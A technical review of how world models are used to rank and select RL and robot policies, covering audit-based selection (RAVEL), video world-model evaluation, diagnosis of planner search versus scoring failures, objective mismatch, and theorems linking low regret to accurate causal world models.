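1. Run every candidate in the frozen model, one that no longer learns, and rank the candidates by average predicted return. No candidate drops out at this stage.
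2. Take a leading candidate and a challenger, and draw a starting condition that played no part in training the model or the policies. Run both policies from it, in the true environment and in the model. This is one audit of the pair.
3. Subtract each policy's model return from its real return to get the model's error, and take the difference between the two errors. Average this difference over the audits and add it to the gap that the model predicted.
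4. Put a confidence interval around the corrected gap. Eliminate a policy only if the whole interval shows that the other one is better.
5. Continue with other pairs until one policy is left or the budget runs out.

Suppose the model predicts that the leader's return is 0.10 higher than the challenger's. In the audits, the leader's real return averages 0.08 less than predicted, and the challenger's averages 0.05 more. The correction is therefore −0.13, which changes the gap to −0.03, in favour of the challenger. With a half-width of 0.1, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.07. It includes zero, so neither policy is eliminated.

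The corrected gap is right on average, however bad the model is. It equals the real gap in the audits plus an adjustment for whether the audited starting conditions happened to favour one policy. The model is used only to compute that adjustment, and a poor model makes it noisy but not biased.

If all the intervals contain the true gaps, RAVEL never eliminates the best candidate, so a sole survivor must be the best. If several survive, the regret of choosing any one of them is at most the width of the interval for the gap between it and the best candidate. That width is infinite if the developer has never audited the pair. These guarantees cover only the candidates in the comparison, so they don't apply to policies the developer has already discarded for low model scores.

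The half-width after $n$ audits of a pair is

$$u = B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2K(K-1)N/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidates, $N$ is the most audits that any pair may receive, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that any interval misses the true gap. The difference between the model's errors for the two policies must always lie between $-B$ and $B$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent values in that range differs from its expected value by more than $u$ with probability at most $2e^{-nu^2/2B^2}$. Multiplying this bound by the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs and the $N$ points at which the audits might stop, then setting the result equal to $\delta$, gives the formula. The intervals therefore remain valid even if the evaluator looks at the results after every audit and uses them to choose the next pair.

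This freedom requires many trials. With ten policies, $B=1$, a cap of 4,000 audits and 95% coverage, the logarithm is $\ln(2\times90\times4{,}000/0.05)=16.48$. For a half-width of 0.1,

$$n = \frac{2\times16.48}{0.1^2}\approx 3{,}297.$$

One pair of policies needs 3,297 audits, and each audit runs both policies, so the pair needs almost 6,600 real episodes. Running all ten policies from the same 3,297 starting conditions would cover every pair with about 33,000 episodes. An evaluator who fixed a single pair and the number of audits in advance would need only 738 audits.

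Even $B=1$ may be too small. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the model's error for one policy can range from −1 to 1, so the difference between two policies' errors can range from −2 to 2. Without further knowledge of the model, $B$ must be 2, and achieving the same half-width requires more than 14,000 audits, well above the cap.

### Results on two simulated control tasks

Ariq and Ahmad's paper is a preprint, and the "real" environment in their experiment is a physics simulator. The two tasks are cheetah-run, in which a two-dimensional cheetah has to run, and walker-walk, in which a two-legged figure has to walk. For each task, Ariq and Ahmad trained policies with three algorithms and three random seeds and kept five checkpoints from each run, which gave 45 policies. The world model was a set of five neural networks trained on 500,000 recorded steps. They ran each policy for 128 simulated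 runs in the model and 50 reference episodes in the physics simulator, each 500 steps long.

The model ranked the policies well. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.962 on cheetah-run and 0.800 on walker-walk, which means about 19 and 99 of the 990 pairs were in the wrong order. These mistakes hardly affected the first choice on cheetah-run but did affect it on walker-walk, as the normalised regret of the chosen policy against the best candidate shows. The comparison method, successive halving, doesn't use a model. It gives the candidates some real trials, drops the worse half and repeats.

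| Task and method | No audits | 2 audits | 4 audits | 8 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, RAVEL | 0.0688 | 0.0322 | 0.0189 | 0.0183 |
| Walker-walk, successive halving | – | 0.0362 | 0.0278 | 0.0115 |
| Cheetah-run, RAVEL | 0.0004 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0001 |
| Cheetah-run, successive halving | – | 0.0144 | 0.0048 | 0.0014 |

The three audit budgets correspond to 16, 32 and 64 real episodes. On walker-walk, RAVEL did better than successive halving with 16 or 32 episodes and worse with 64. A model ranking is most useful when real evidence is scarce, and here 64 episodes were enough to make it unnecessary. On cheetah-run, choosing after two or four audits was slightly worse than following the model's ranking, because the noise from the small real sample outweighed the error it removed.

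When Ariq and Ahmad enlarged the pool from 8 to 32 candidate policies, the regret from relying on the model alone rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on walker-walk, as the optimizer's curse would suggest, but fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on cheetah-run. They drew all their pools from the same 45 policies, so these trends may not hold for newly trained agents.

RAVEL rarely certified its choice. With two or four audits it certified no decision on either task, and with eight it certified 13.2% on cheetah-run and none on walker-walk. The intervals contained the true gaps 99.98% and 99.75% of the time, against a required minimum of 93%, so they were much wider than necessary. They were this wide because, with ten policies, a cap of eight audits and 95% coverage, the formula gives a half-width of $1.6B$ after eight audits. The assumption that the errors differ by at most $B$ gives a narrower interval without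 any trials.

Before the experiment, Ariq and Ahmad set the target that RAVEL should need half as many real episodes as selection without a model. RAVEL reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 1.33 on walker-walk and did not reduce it on cheetah-run, so it missed the target on both. A clause in their analysis code would have counted cheetah-run as a success, but they disregarded the clause because it was not part of their stated criterion.

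Starting both policies from the same condition was meant to save trials, because errors that the two policies share would cancel and the corrected gap would vary less. But the correlation between the two errors was only 0.007 on cheetah-run and 0.090 on walker-walk. Two policies that start in the same position soon move differently and meet different errors in the model. Halving the variance would have required a correlation of 0.5. Even that would not have narrowed RAVEL's intervals, since their width depends on the largest possible error difference and not on the variance.

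In a further test, ten policies per task were trained for another 500 gradient steps in the frozen model. Real returns fell by an average of 22.43 on cheetah-run and 28.50 on walker-walk. One cheetah policy's return in the physics simulator dropped from 328.8 to 150.0, while its model score rose from 371.6 to 372.9. Those returns are far above the range of 40 to 116 for the 45 original policies, so they are presumably on another scale. Two or four audits detected none of the failures, and eight detected two thirds of them on cheetah-run and none on walker-walk.

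Average returns in the model also fell, by 4.56 and 17.45, so the extra training did not improve the policy even in the model. This weakens the evidence that the policy exploited the model's errors. The test does show that a policy can get much worse in the environment while its returns in the model change little or not at all.

### Ranking robot policies in video world models

A video world model generates the images a robot's camera would record after each action, so a policy can act on these images instead of a real scene. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then judges from the video whether the policy completed the task.

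*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four policies on tasks for a two-armed robot, such as placing a cup and handing over a block, with 40 trials per task. Over three tasks, Pearson's $r$ between success rates in the model and on the robot averaged 0.942, and the MMRV averaged 0.044. A conventional simulator of the same robot and tasks did worse, with 0.411 and 0.261.

Li and colleagues do not report regret, but the MMRV puts an upper bound on it. On two of the three tasks the MMRV was zero, so the model's first choice was also the best policy in the real trials. On the third, striking a block, it was 0.133, which for four policies means a regret of at most 0.27 in success rate. The correlations are less informative with so few policies. For four policies, the correlation $r$ between two unrelated, normally distributed quantities is equally likely to take any value from −1 to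 1, so a value above the 0.887 found for striking a block would occur by chance about once in 18 times. The real ranking is also uncertain, because a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.08 after 40 trials.

The result also depends on how the policy's actions enter the model. Li and colleagues feed in the policy's internal encoding of an action instead of the action itself. With two other encodings, $r$ was −0.862 and −0.333. Their own encoding reached 0.939 in that comparison, but its MMRV was 0.192, so there were sizeable ranking errors despite the high correlation. The model's predictions may partly reflect characteristics of each policy's encoding rather than the effects of its actions.

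The WorldGym project began with *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), which compared policies' success rates in a video model with those in a conventional simulator. It reports that the video model preserved the order of the policies, but it does not report regret. A later version, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues), compares the model with real robots. It reports that success rates in the two are highly correlated, and that both give the same ranking across different versions, sizes and training checkpoints of the policies.

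The meaning of such a correlation depends on which results it compares. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym test with three policies and 17 tasks, using published success rates from real robots. It calculates correlations over the 17 tasks for each policy, and over all 51 policy-task pairs. A model that correctly predicts which tasks are difficult can have a high correlation for every policy and still put the policies in the wrong order on every task.

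Other tests use more policies or more runs. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compares eight policies with a leaderboard of real-world results and reports an $r$ of 0.989 and a $\rho$ of 0.970. Swapping any two neighbours in a perfect ranking of eight policies gives a $\rho$ of 0.976, whether they are at the top or the bottom, so a reader cannot tell from these figures whether the best policy came first. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares seven world models in more than 324,000 simulated runs, with matching runs on real robots, to test whether the models preserve the relative outcomes of policies.

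A simulator that agrees with real trials on one set of policies may not agree with them on another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang, for example, trained a model partly on recordings of a policy called OpenVLA, and the model underrated that policy on all four groups of tasks. Averaged over the groups, OpenVLA succeeded in 67% of runs in the conventional simulator and 42% in the model. When they added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, the model overrated the policy. At the lowest noise level, the noisy policy succeeded in 9% of runs in the simulator and 50% in the model.

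The model ranked the three noisy versions correctly among themselves, but it ranked the least noisy one above the original policy, although the lead of 8 percentage points is within the margin of error. A developer who chose between those two by predicted success rate would have picked the noisy version, with a regret of about 0.58 in success rate.

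## Finding out why a bad action was chosen

Suppose three agents each leave a Worn machine unrepaired, and each has a regret of 0.181. The first has a world model that puts the probability of wear at 0.9, so it ranks Run highest. The second has a perfect model, but its planner, the part of an agent that proposes actions and compares them, never proposes a repair. The third also has a perfect model and considers both actions, but it scores them only by their immediate reward, which is higher for running. A more accurate model would correct only the first agent's choice. The second agent's planner has to search more widely, and the third agent needs a different score.

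A planner can check both actions of the machine, but a robot's planner can try only a small sample of the endlessly many possible sequences of movements. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed tests that separate the possible causes of a bad choice for simulated robots that plan from camera images. Each robot has to make the scene match a goal image. Its planner samples 300 action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and scores each one, mainly by the distance between the predicted final image and the goal image in the model's internal encoding. It keeps the 10 sequences with the lowest scores, samples 300 new ones around them, and repeats. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method (CEM).

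In the PushT task, a disc has to push a T-shaped block to a given position and angle, then stop at its own goal position. CEM tries 9,000 candidate sequences over 30 rounds before the disc moves. Jia and colleagues made each goal by replaying 30 recorded actions from a demonstration and using the final scene as the target. The recorded actions are therefore a known solution, so every failure was avoidable. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the whole plan counts as one decision, each failed plan has a regret of 1.

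### Three tests of a failed plan

Jia and colleagues first ran the planner's candidates in the simulator. They used 64 PushT tasks and a world model called DINO-WM, and for each task they recorded and ran 900 of the 9,000 candidates. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 44 tasks. Of the other 20 tasks, only three had a successful candidate among the 900, so even a perfect choice among those recorded would have left 17 failures.

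The second test checks whether the planner would have chosen a good sequence if it had sampled one. It uses the model's prediction again to calculate the planner's cost for the known solution. If this cost is lower than that of every candidate, Jia and colleagues call the failure a search failure. Otherwise it is a scoring failure, because the planner scored at least one candidate at least as well as a sequence that works. In all 17 tasks, the known solution had a lower cost than every candidate. In one task, its cost was 0.091, while the lowest cost among the 900 candidates was 0.33.

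They then applied the test to tasks kept for evaluation and to three other environments. In Wall, a moving point has to pass through a door. In Metaworld, a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen.

| Environment | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
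| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

A scoring failure can occur because the model predicts the wrong outcome or because the cost ranks even real outcomes badly. To find out which, Jia and colleagues executed the plans, encoded an image of the scene the robot actually reached, and calculated the same cost from it. They measured how well each version of the cost separates success from failure by the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one. A useless cost scores 0.5. On Metaworld with DINO-WM, the cost scored 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predictions.

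The goal measure was therefore sound, and the error was in the predictions. The median predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solution and 0.32 for CEM's lowest-cost candidate, but their real costs were 0 and 0.63. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. When one plan for a task succeeded and another failed, the successful plan had the lower real cost in 98% of pairs but the lower predicted cost in only 25%. The 25% is worse than chance because CEM's search favors plans whose cost the model underestimates.

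If the cost had also scored about 0.5 on real outcomes, the goal measure itself would have been wrong. Jia and colleagues did not find this in their short tasks. The nearest case is the official version of Metaworld, where the goal lies 100 steps ahead and a plan covers only 30, so no plan can reach it, and the right first moves may not make the scene look more like the goal image. In all 44 failures, an expert's first 30 actions had a cost at least as high as that of CEM's best candidate. A better model or a larger search would not fix such a cost. Jia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Joyjeet Singh, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, in which a better objective fixed most failures on a navigation task with distant goals.

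A bad model and a bad goal measure cannot always be clearly separated. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives the example of a video game in which a bullet that hits the centre of a target earns 20 points. A flawed model predicts a garbled image of the explosion, one that the game never produces. A reward function can be correct for every image from the game and still give this one any value, so testing the function on real outcomes would not reveal the problem.

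Talvitie's solution is to run the model and the environment side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward function to give each predicted image the reward the environment gave at that step. The garbled explosion then gets a reward of 20, and planning can succeed even though the image is wrong. In his experiments, this produced good plans from a flawed model, whereas a "perfect" reward function could lead to very bad ones.

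### How much a wrong ranking can cost

Let $c_{\text{real}}(a)$ be the cost of a plan's real outcome, $\hat a$ the plan that the planner chooses from its candidates $C$, and $a^\star$ the best of all possible plans. The regret of the choice, measured in cost, is the sum of two parts:

$$c_{\text{real}}(\hat a)-c_{\text{real}}(a^\star)=\Big[c_{\text{real}}(\hat a)-\min_{a\in C}c_{\text{real}}(a)\Big]+\Big[\min_{a\in C}c_{\text{real}}(a)-c_{\text{real}}(a^\star)\Big].$$

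The first bracket is the loss from choosing badly among the candidates. The second is the loss from having no better candidate. Jia and colleagues give a bound on the expected value of the first. If there are $N$ candidates and the predicted cost of each is its real cost plus an error, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{\text{real}}(\hat a)\big]-\min_{a\in C}c_{\text{real}}(a)\;\le\;2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N},$$

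where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\sigma$ measures the size of the errors. The bound assumes that the errors average zero, that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the errors are independent of the real costs. The planner must also have fixed its candidates without regard to the errors. The errors may depend on one another, and an error common to all candidates does not count towards $\sigma$, because it cancels in the ranking.

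As with the regret of a single decision, the chosen plan's real cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most the difference between their errors. This difference is at most the highest error minus the lowest, and the highest and lowest errors each have an expected size of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

With $\sigma=0.05$ and 9,000 candidates, the bound is $0.1\times\sqrt{2\times9.105}\approx0.43$. Four times as many candidates would raise it only to 0.46, but doubling the errors would raise it to 0.85. Adding candidates can only reduce the loss that arises when the candidate set lacks a better plan, so a larger search is worthwhile when the errors are small. When the errors are large, a larger search mostly gives the planner more chances to pick an overrated plan, which is the optimizer's curse.

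Jia and colleagues don't claim that the bound holds for CEM, which chooses later candidates by the predicted costs of earlier ones. The errors of real models also don't average zero and aren't independent of the action. They tested the idea separately on fixed sets of plans that they had already executed. On PushT, the 900 candidates included a successful plan in 73% of tasks, and the plan with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 69%. On Metaworld, they used sets of 30 action sequences taken from demonstrations, which included a successful sequence in 95% of tasks. The sequence with the lowest real cost succeeded in 80% of tasks, but the one with the lowest cost predicted using DINO-WM succeeded in only 50%, little better than the 45% for a random choice.

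### What the remedies achieved

The remedy for a search failure is more or better candidates, while the remedy for a scoring failure is a better model or plans that depend less on the model's ranking. Jia and colleagues tried several remedies of each kind.

Increasing the samples per CEM round from 300 to 1,200 raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM, and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with either model, but the real cost fell in only about half of them. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, though that rise could be due to chance. Searching less did not help on Metaworld either, as CEM with a tenth of the samples still found failing plans that ranked above the known solution.

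Demonstrations can supply better candidates. Jia and colleagues retrieved recorded action sequences that begin and end with the robot in roughly the right positions, and used them in two ways. A warm start adds 100 of them to CEM's first round, and the search then continues as usual. With averaging, the robot executes the mean of the 30 closest sequences without using the model. The table gives successes, with two figures for the warm start where they tested two models.

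| Environment | Most common failure | Warm start | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 tasks) | Search | 80 and 79 | 44 |
| Wall (64) | Search | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld (168 new tasks) | Scoring | 100 and 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa (90) | Scoring | 77 and 77 | 88 |

Averaging fails on Wall because the recorded paths go through the door at different times, so their mean runs into the wall. On Metaworld, choosing among the same 30 sequences by the model's predicted cost solved only 84 and 87 tasks, fewer than without ranking.

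The advantage of averaging is narrower than it appears from the totals. Retrieval uses the hand's goal position, and without that information averaging solved 13 of the Metaworld tasks instead of 127. Most of its lead over the warm start comes from placing the hand correctly, and when only the object's position counts, the lead could be due to chance. On RoboCasa, the single closest sequence also solved 88 tasks, and standing still solved 69, so those tasks hardly test averaging.

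The warm start also worked better on Metaworld than Jia and colleagues had predicted. On the original 112 tasks, it raised successes from 45 to 88 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 72 with JEPA-WM, even though none of CEM's failures on those tasks were search failures. They attribute this to the search staying near the demonstrations it starts from, where the model is more accurate.

On RoboCasa, they also tried to repair the scoring with a new cost that compared the change the model predicts, relative to standing still, with the change the goal requires. On recorded plans, it ranked a success above a failure 77% of the time, up from 55%. But when CEM minimized the new cost, the number of tasks solved fell from 75 to 74 with DINO-WM and stayed at 80 with V-JEPA-2-AC. The search had found new plans that scored well but failed. Training the models further on demonstrations from the same kitchen helped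 more, raising successes from 75 to 82 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC. They tested each model only on demonstrations it had not trained on.

These environments differ in many ways besides their typical failure. Jia and colleagues therefore kept PushT fixed and degraded only the model, by rounding its weights more and more coarsely. With DINO-WM at full precision, 22% of failures in a development set were scoring failures, and on 96 new episodes the warm start beat averaging by 86 to 53. With 4-bit weights, 91% of failures were scoring failures, and averaging won by 53 to 6. The cause of failure therefore depends on the model as well as the task. It also depends on the distance to the goal, since doubling that distance turned about half of DINO-WM's failures on PushT into scoring failures.

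### Limits of the diagnosis

The tests were more useful for explaining these results than for guiding decisions. Jia and colleagues wrote a rule for choosing between the warm start and averaging, based partly on the share of tasks that CEM fails by scoring. Over ten combinations of model and precision, following the rule solved 678 of 960 new episodes, while always using the better of the two remedies solved 530. But comparing CEM's success rate with that of averaging, or trying both remedies, led to the same choice as the rule in every setting, so a developer who only wants to choose between these remedies does not need the diagnosis.

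The label helped explain individual failures. For 188 of CEM's failures, exactly one of the two remedies worked. The label matched that remedy in 151 of them, compared with about 136 expected from uninformative labels. The evidence came mainly from DINO-WM, and for JEPA-WM alone the difference could be due to chance.

A label also depends on which known solution and which candidates are compared. A search failure means the planner would have picked the known solution over the candidates it tried, but a larger search might still miss it. In a scoring failure, the planner may also have missed another solution that ranks better. The tests require a known solution for every failure, so they only work on tasks that a person or another system can already do. Jia and colleagues add that their evidence on search failures comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks, that every environment was simulated,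 and that all but one of the models use the same image encoder.

### Why a model trained to predict can rank actions badly

Training a world model usually means maximising the probability it assigns to recorded transitions. Every transition counts equally, whether or not an error there could change a decision, and this causes objective mismatch. The recordings add to the problem because they come mostly from behaviour that was useful to people or earlier policies, while a planner also uses the model to predict the results of actions that nobody has tried.

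In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nathan Lambert and colleagues tested whether more accurate models help a planner earn more reward. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a running robot. On test data covering the whole range of possible states, a model's accuracy showed no clear relation to the reward a planner earned with it. In the pole task, reward and accuracy often peaked at different points in training.

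They also showed that a small change can make a good model bad for planning. The planner earned a reward of 176 with the original model. They then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without reducing accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on recorded data rose slightly. Ordinary training does not search for such a model, but it could still produce one because its objective does not penalize low reward.

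The mismatch may matter less than this under some conditions. Wei and colleagues point out that learning from one-step predictions is optimal in theory if the agent keeps track of every model consistent with the data and plans with all of them. This calculation is generally intractable, so agents plan with one model or a few. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) considers the mismatch often acceptable for a single task, where a model can safely specialise in the situations its agent meets, but critical when the environment changes.

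### Noise on good and on bad plans

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) shows which prediction errors most reduce a planner's success. The researchers gave a planner a perfect model of a simple task, moving a point from the centre of a square to a random goal. The planner sampled 100 action sequences and chose the one with the lowest predicted cost. The researchers ranked the sequences by true cost and added random noise to the predictions for ten of them at a time, from the ten best to the ten worst. For each setting, they ran 500 trials and counted how often the point ended within 0.1 of the goal.

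Noise on the predicted positions reduced success sharply when it affected the ten best sequences and hardly at all when it affected any others. It usually made a sequence look worse than it was, so the best one was still chosen if its own prediction was clean. When the noise was added directly to the costs, the damage shrank more gradually as the noise moved to worse sequences. The exception was noise on only the ten best, which did moderate harm because one of those ten often received a low cost by chance, and any of them was a good choice.

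Nair and colleagues also proved that the chosen sequence's cost is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best sequence's if two conditions hold. The error in the best sequence's predicted cost must be below $\varepsilon$, and the error for every sequence that is worse than the best by a gap $g>\varepsilon$ must be below $g-\varepsilon$. The model can therefore be less accurate about worse sequences. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error must be below 0.4 for a sequence that is 0.5 worse than the best, but below 0.05 for one that is 0.15 worse.

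Errors on bad plans can still cause failures if they exceed this tolerance. The noise in the experiment was random, limited in size, and spread over 100 fixed sequences, whereas CEM tries thousands of sequences and moves towards those with the lowest predicted cost. This is how it found the overrated plans on Metaworld. Accuracy on good plans is therefore enough only if the model does not predict an even lower cost for some bad plan.

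### Training a model to get the values right

If only errors that affect value can change a decision, a model could train on those errors directly. Farahmand and colleagues proposed this as value-aware model learning. In place of the difference between the predicted and the actual next state, their loss measures the difference in value:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\,V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\,V(s')\Big)^2,$$

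where $P$ and $\hat P$ are again the true and the predicted probabilities of the next state, and $V$ is an estimate of how valuable each state is. Apart from the discount factor and any reward error, the quantity inside the brackets is the one-step error from the simulation identity. A model of the machine would pay nothing for predicting its colour wrongly, but it would pay for a wrong probability of wear.

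The agent needs $V$ to train the model, but it also needs the model in order to learn $V$. In the faulty machine model, a Good machine is worth only 0.82 more than a Worn one, while the true difference is 1.03. A loss calculated with those values would understate the effect of the model's error.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems. The agent's value estimates are often meaningless in states it has never visited. The model can then reduce its loss by predicting an unvisited state that happens to have the right estimated value, and this prediction becomes badly wrong when the estimates change. The loss can also have sharp ridges and flat stretches, which make training unstable.

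VaGraM returns to predicting states but weights each part of the error by how strongly the estimated value responds to it. The model must therefore predict a robot's angle precisely if a small change in the angle changes the value a great deal, but an error in predicting a background cloud adds little to the loss if the value hardly depends on the cloud. Because the model still has to predict the observed next state, its predictions are less likely to drift into unvisited regions.

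Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM by the reward that agents earned, mainly on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. As they made the model smaller, agents with ordinary models quickly did worse, while those with VaGraM kept their performance. Adding up to 15 irrelevant numbers to the robot's observations greatly reduced the performance of both methods, but with all 15 the VaGraM agent could still stay stable and move forward a little, while the ordinary agent did no better than a random policy. On the standard tasks, without these handicaps, the two methods did about equally well, except on a four-legged robot, where VaGraM earned more. VaGraM thus helped most when the model could not predict everything accurately.

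## Inferring the accuracy of an agent's model from its regret

An agent that plans well with an accurate world model has low regret, but low regret does not show that the model is accurate. For example, an agent that repairs a Worn machine has no regret, but its choice shows only that it acts as if the probability of wear, which is actually 0.5, were below 8/9.

A second task can narrow the range. Suppose that running a Worn machine pays $w$ instead of 0.25 and nothing else changes. Running it for ever is then worth $10w$. Setting this equal to the value of a repair gives the wear probability at which an exact planner is indifferent between the two actions:

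$$p=\frac{0.85-w}{0.45+0.9\,w}.$$

The agent repairs the machine if the wear probability in its model is below this figure, which is 0.654 for a pay of 0.35 and 0.468 for a pay of 0.45. If an agent repairs in the first case and runs in the second, its model's wear probability is therefore between 0.468 and 0.654. An observer can narrow this range as far as they want by testing more pays between 0.35 and 0.45. An agent with the right model switches from repairing to running at a pay of 0.431.

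Low regret at every pay limits how far the agent's switch from repairing to running can be from 0.431. In the true environment, running a Worn machine has a regret of $0.431-w$ when the pay is below 0.431, and repairing it has a regret of $2.64\,(w-0.431)$ when the pay is above 0.431. If an agent's regret never exceeds 0.05, it must repair at every pay below 0.381 and run at every pay above 0.450. Its switch therefore corresponds to a wear probability between 0.468 and 0.591. If its regret never exceeds 0.01, the range shrinks to between 0.493 and 0.518.

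The observer has to know everything about the machine except the wear probability, and the agent has to choose well at levels of pay it may never have encountered. Two theorems extend this reasoning to whole environments, one by varying the environment and the other by varying the goal.

### Low regret when the environment changes

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) represent an environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the result.

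They then consider changes to the environment that fix a variable at some value, shift it or flip it, regardless of the other variables. A change may occur only with a given probability, and it may also hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise in the new environment. If it still makes the best decision after every such change, an observer can work out from its decisions alone every arrow and probability among the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly.

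The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The decision does not alter any variable that affects the utility. This excludes the machine, because a repair changes its state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption, which they use mainly to simplify the proof.
- No single policy is best whatever the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could choose well without knowing anything about them.

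Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of another but not its average, and so never affects the expected utility.

The recovery works by finding the point where a choice switches. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two hidden diseases, X and Y. An observer wants to know how common Y is among patients whom a treatment has cured of X. Giving these patients the painkiller is worth 0.5 if they have Y and −0.25 if they do not. The doctor withholds it, so the observer learns only that the probability of Y is below one third.

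Suppose the doctor learns that a patient comes from the cured group with probability $q$, and otherwise from a group in which everyone has X alone, for whom the painkiller is worth 0.4. The doctor gives the painkiller when $q$ is low and withholds it when $q$ is high. If the doctor switches at $q=0.8$, then 0.8 times the painkiller's value for the cured group, plus $0.2\times0.4$, must equal zero. The painkiller's value for the cured group is therefore −0.1, and the probability of Y is 0.2.

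Repeating the procedure with X induced instead of cured, at least as a thought experiment, gives the probability of Y when X is induced. If the two probabilities differ, X is a cause of Y. A correlation between the diseases would not show that X causes Y, because Y might cause X, in which case curing X would not change how common Y is.

The doctor's decisions need not be perfect for this inference to work approximately. If the regret is at most 0.02, the switch comes between $q=0.76$ and $q=0.84$, which puts the inferred probability of Y between 0.165 and 0.232. Halving the regret roughly halves the error. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, provided that the same limit on regret holds after every change. The recovered diagram may lack causal links whose effects are about as small as the regret, but it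 contains no false links. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model can choose with a regret proportional to the model's error.

A test of the procedure used 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. A simulated agent chose the better of two decisions unless the worse one was within the permitted regret, in which case it chose at random. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in utility between the two decisions before any change, the procedure still identified the cause in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated agent was built to stay within the regret limit, so the experiment tests the procedure, not whether trained agents learn causal models.

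### Low regret across many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The machine meets all these conditions, so the paper's theorem applies to it.

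The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action in one of them, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these subgoals in sequence, and a goal may also offer alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

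The failure rate $\delta$, a form of regret relative to the best possible result, measures the agent's competence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best policy's. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

An observer can recover a transition probability, such as the probability that running a Good machine wears it out, by offering the agent a choice of two bets. The machine starts Worn. The agent can begin with Run to bet that the machine will wear out at most $k$ times in ten runs from Good, or with Repair to bet that it will wear out more than $k$ times. The agent can return the machine to Good between runs but can't influence how often it wears out, so its first action shows only which of the two outcomes it considers more likely.

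As the observer raises $k$ from 0 to 10, an exact planner switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches the median number of wears under its model. This happens at $k=5$ with the right model and at $k=9$ with a model that puts the probability of wear at 0.9. The observer estimates the model's probability as $(k-\tfrac12)/10$ at the switch, which gives 0.45 and 0.85. With 100 runs, the estimate for the right model is 0.495.

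An agent with the faulty model does very badly on some of these goals. At $k=8$, it bets that the machine will wear out at least nine times in ten runs. In the true environment this bet succeeds about 1% of the time and the opposite bet about 99%, so the agent's failure rate is 0.99. An agent with a lower failure rate on every such goal cannot make the same choices.

Less competent agents still reveal a good deal if the goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of up to 0.5, the switch in ten runs may come anywhere from $k=4$ to $k=6$, so the estimate is between 0.35 and 0.55. In 100 runs, it must come between 48 and 52, so the estimate is between 0.475 and 0.515. For a transition with probability $p$, Richens and colleagues prove the general bound

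$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

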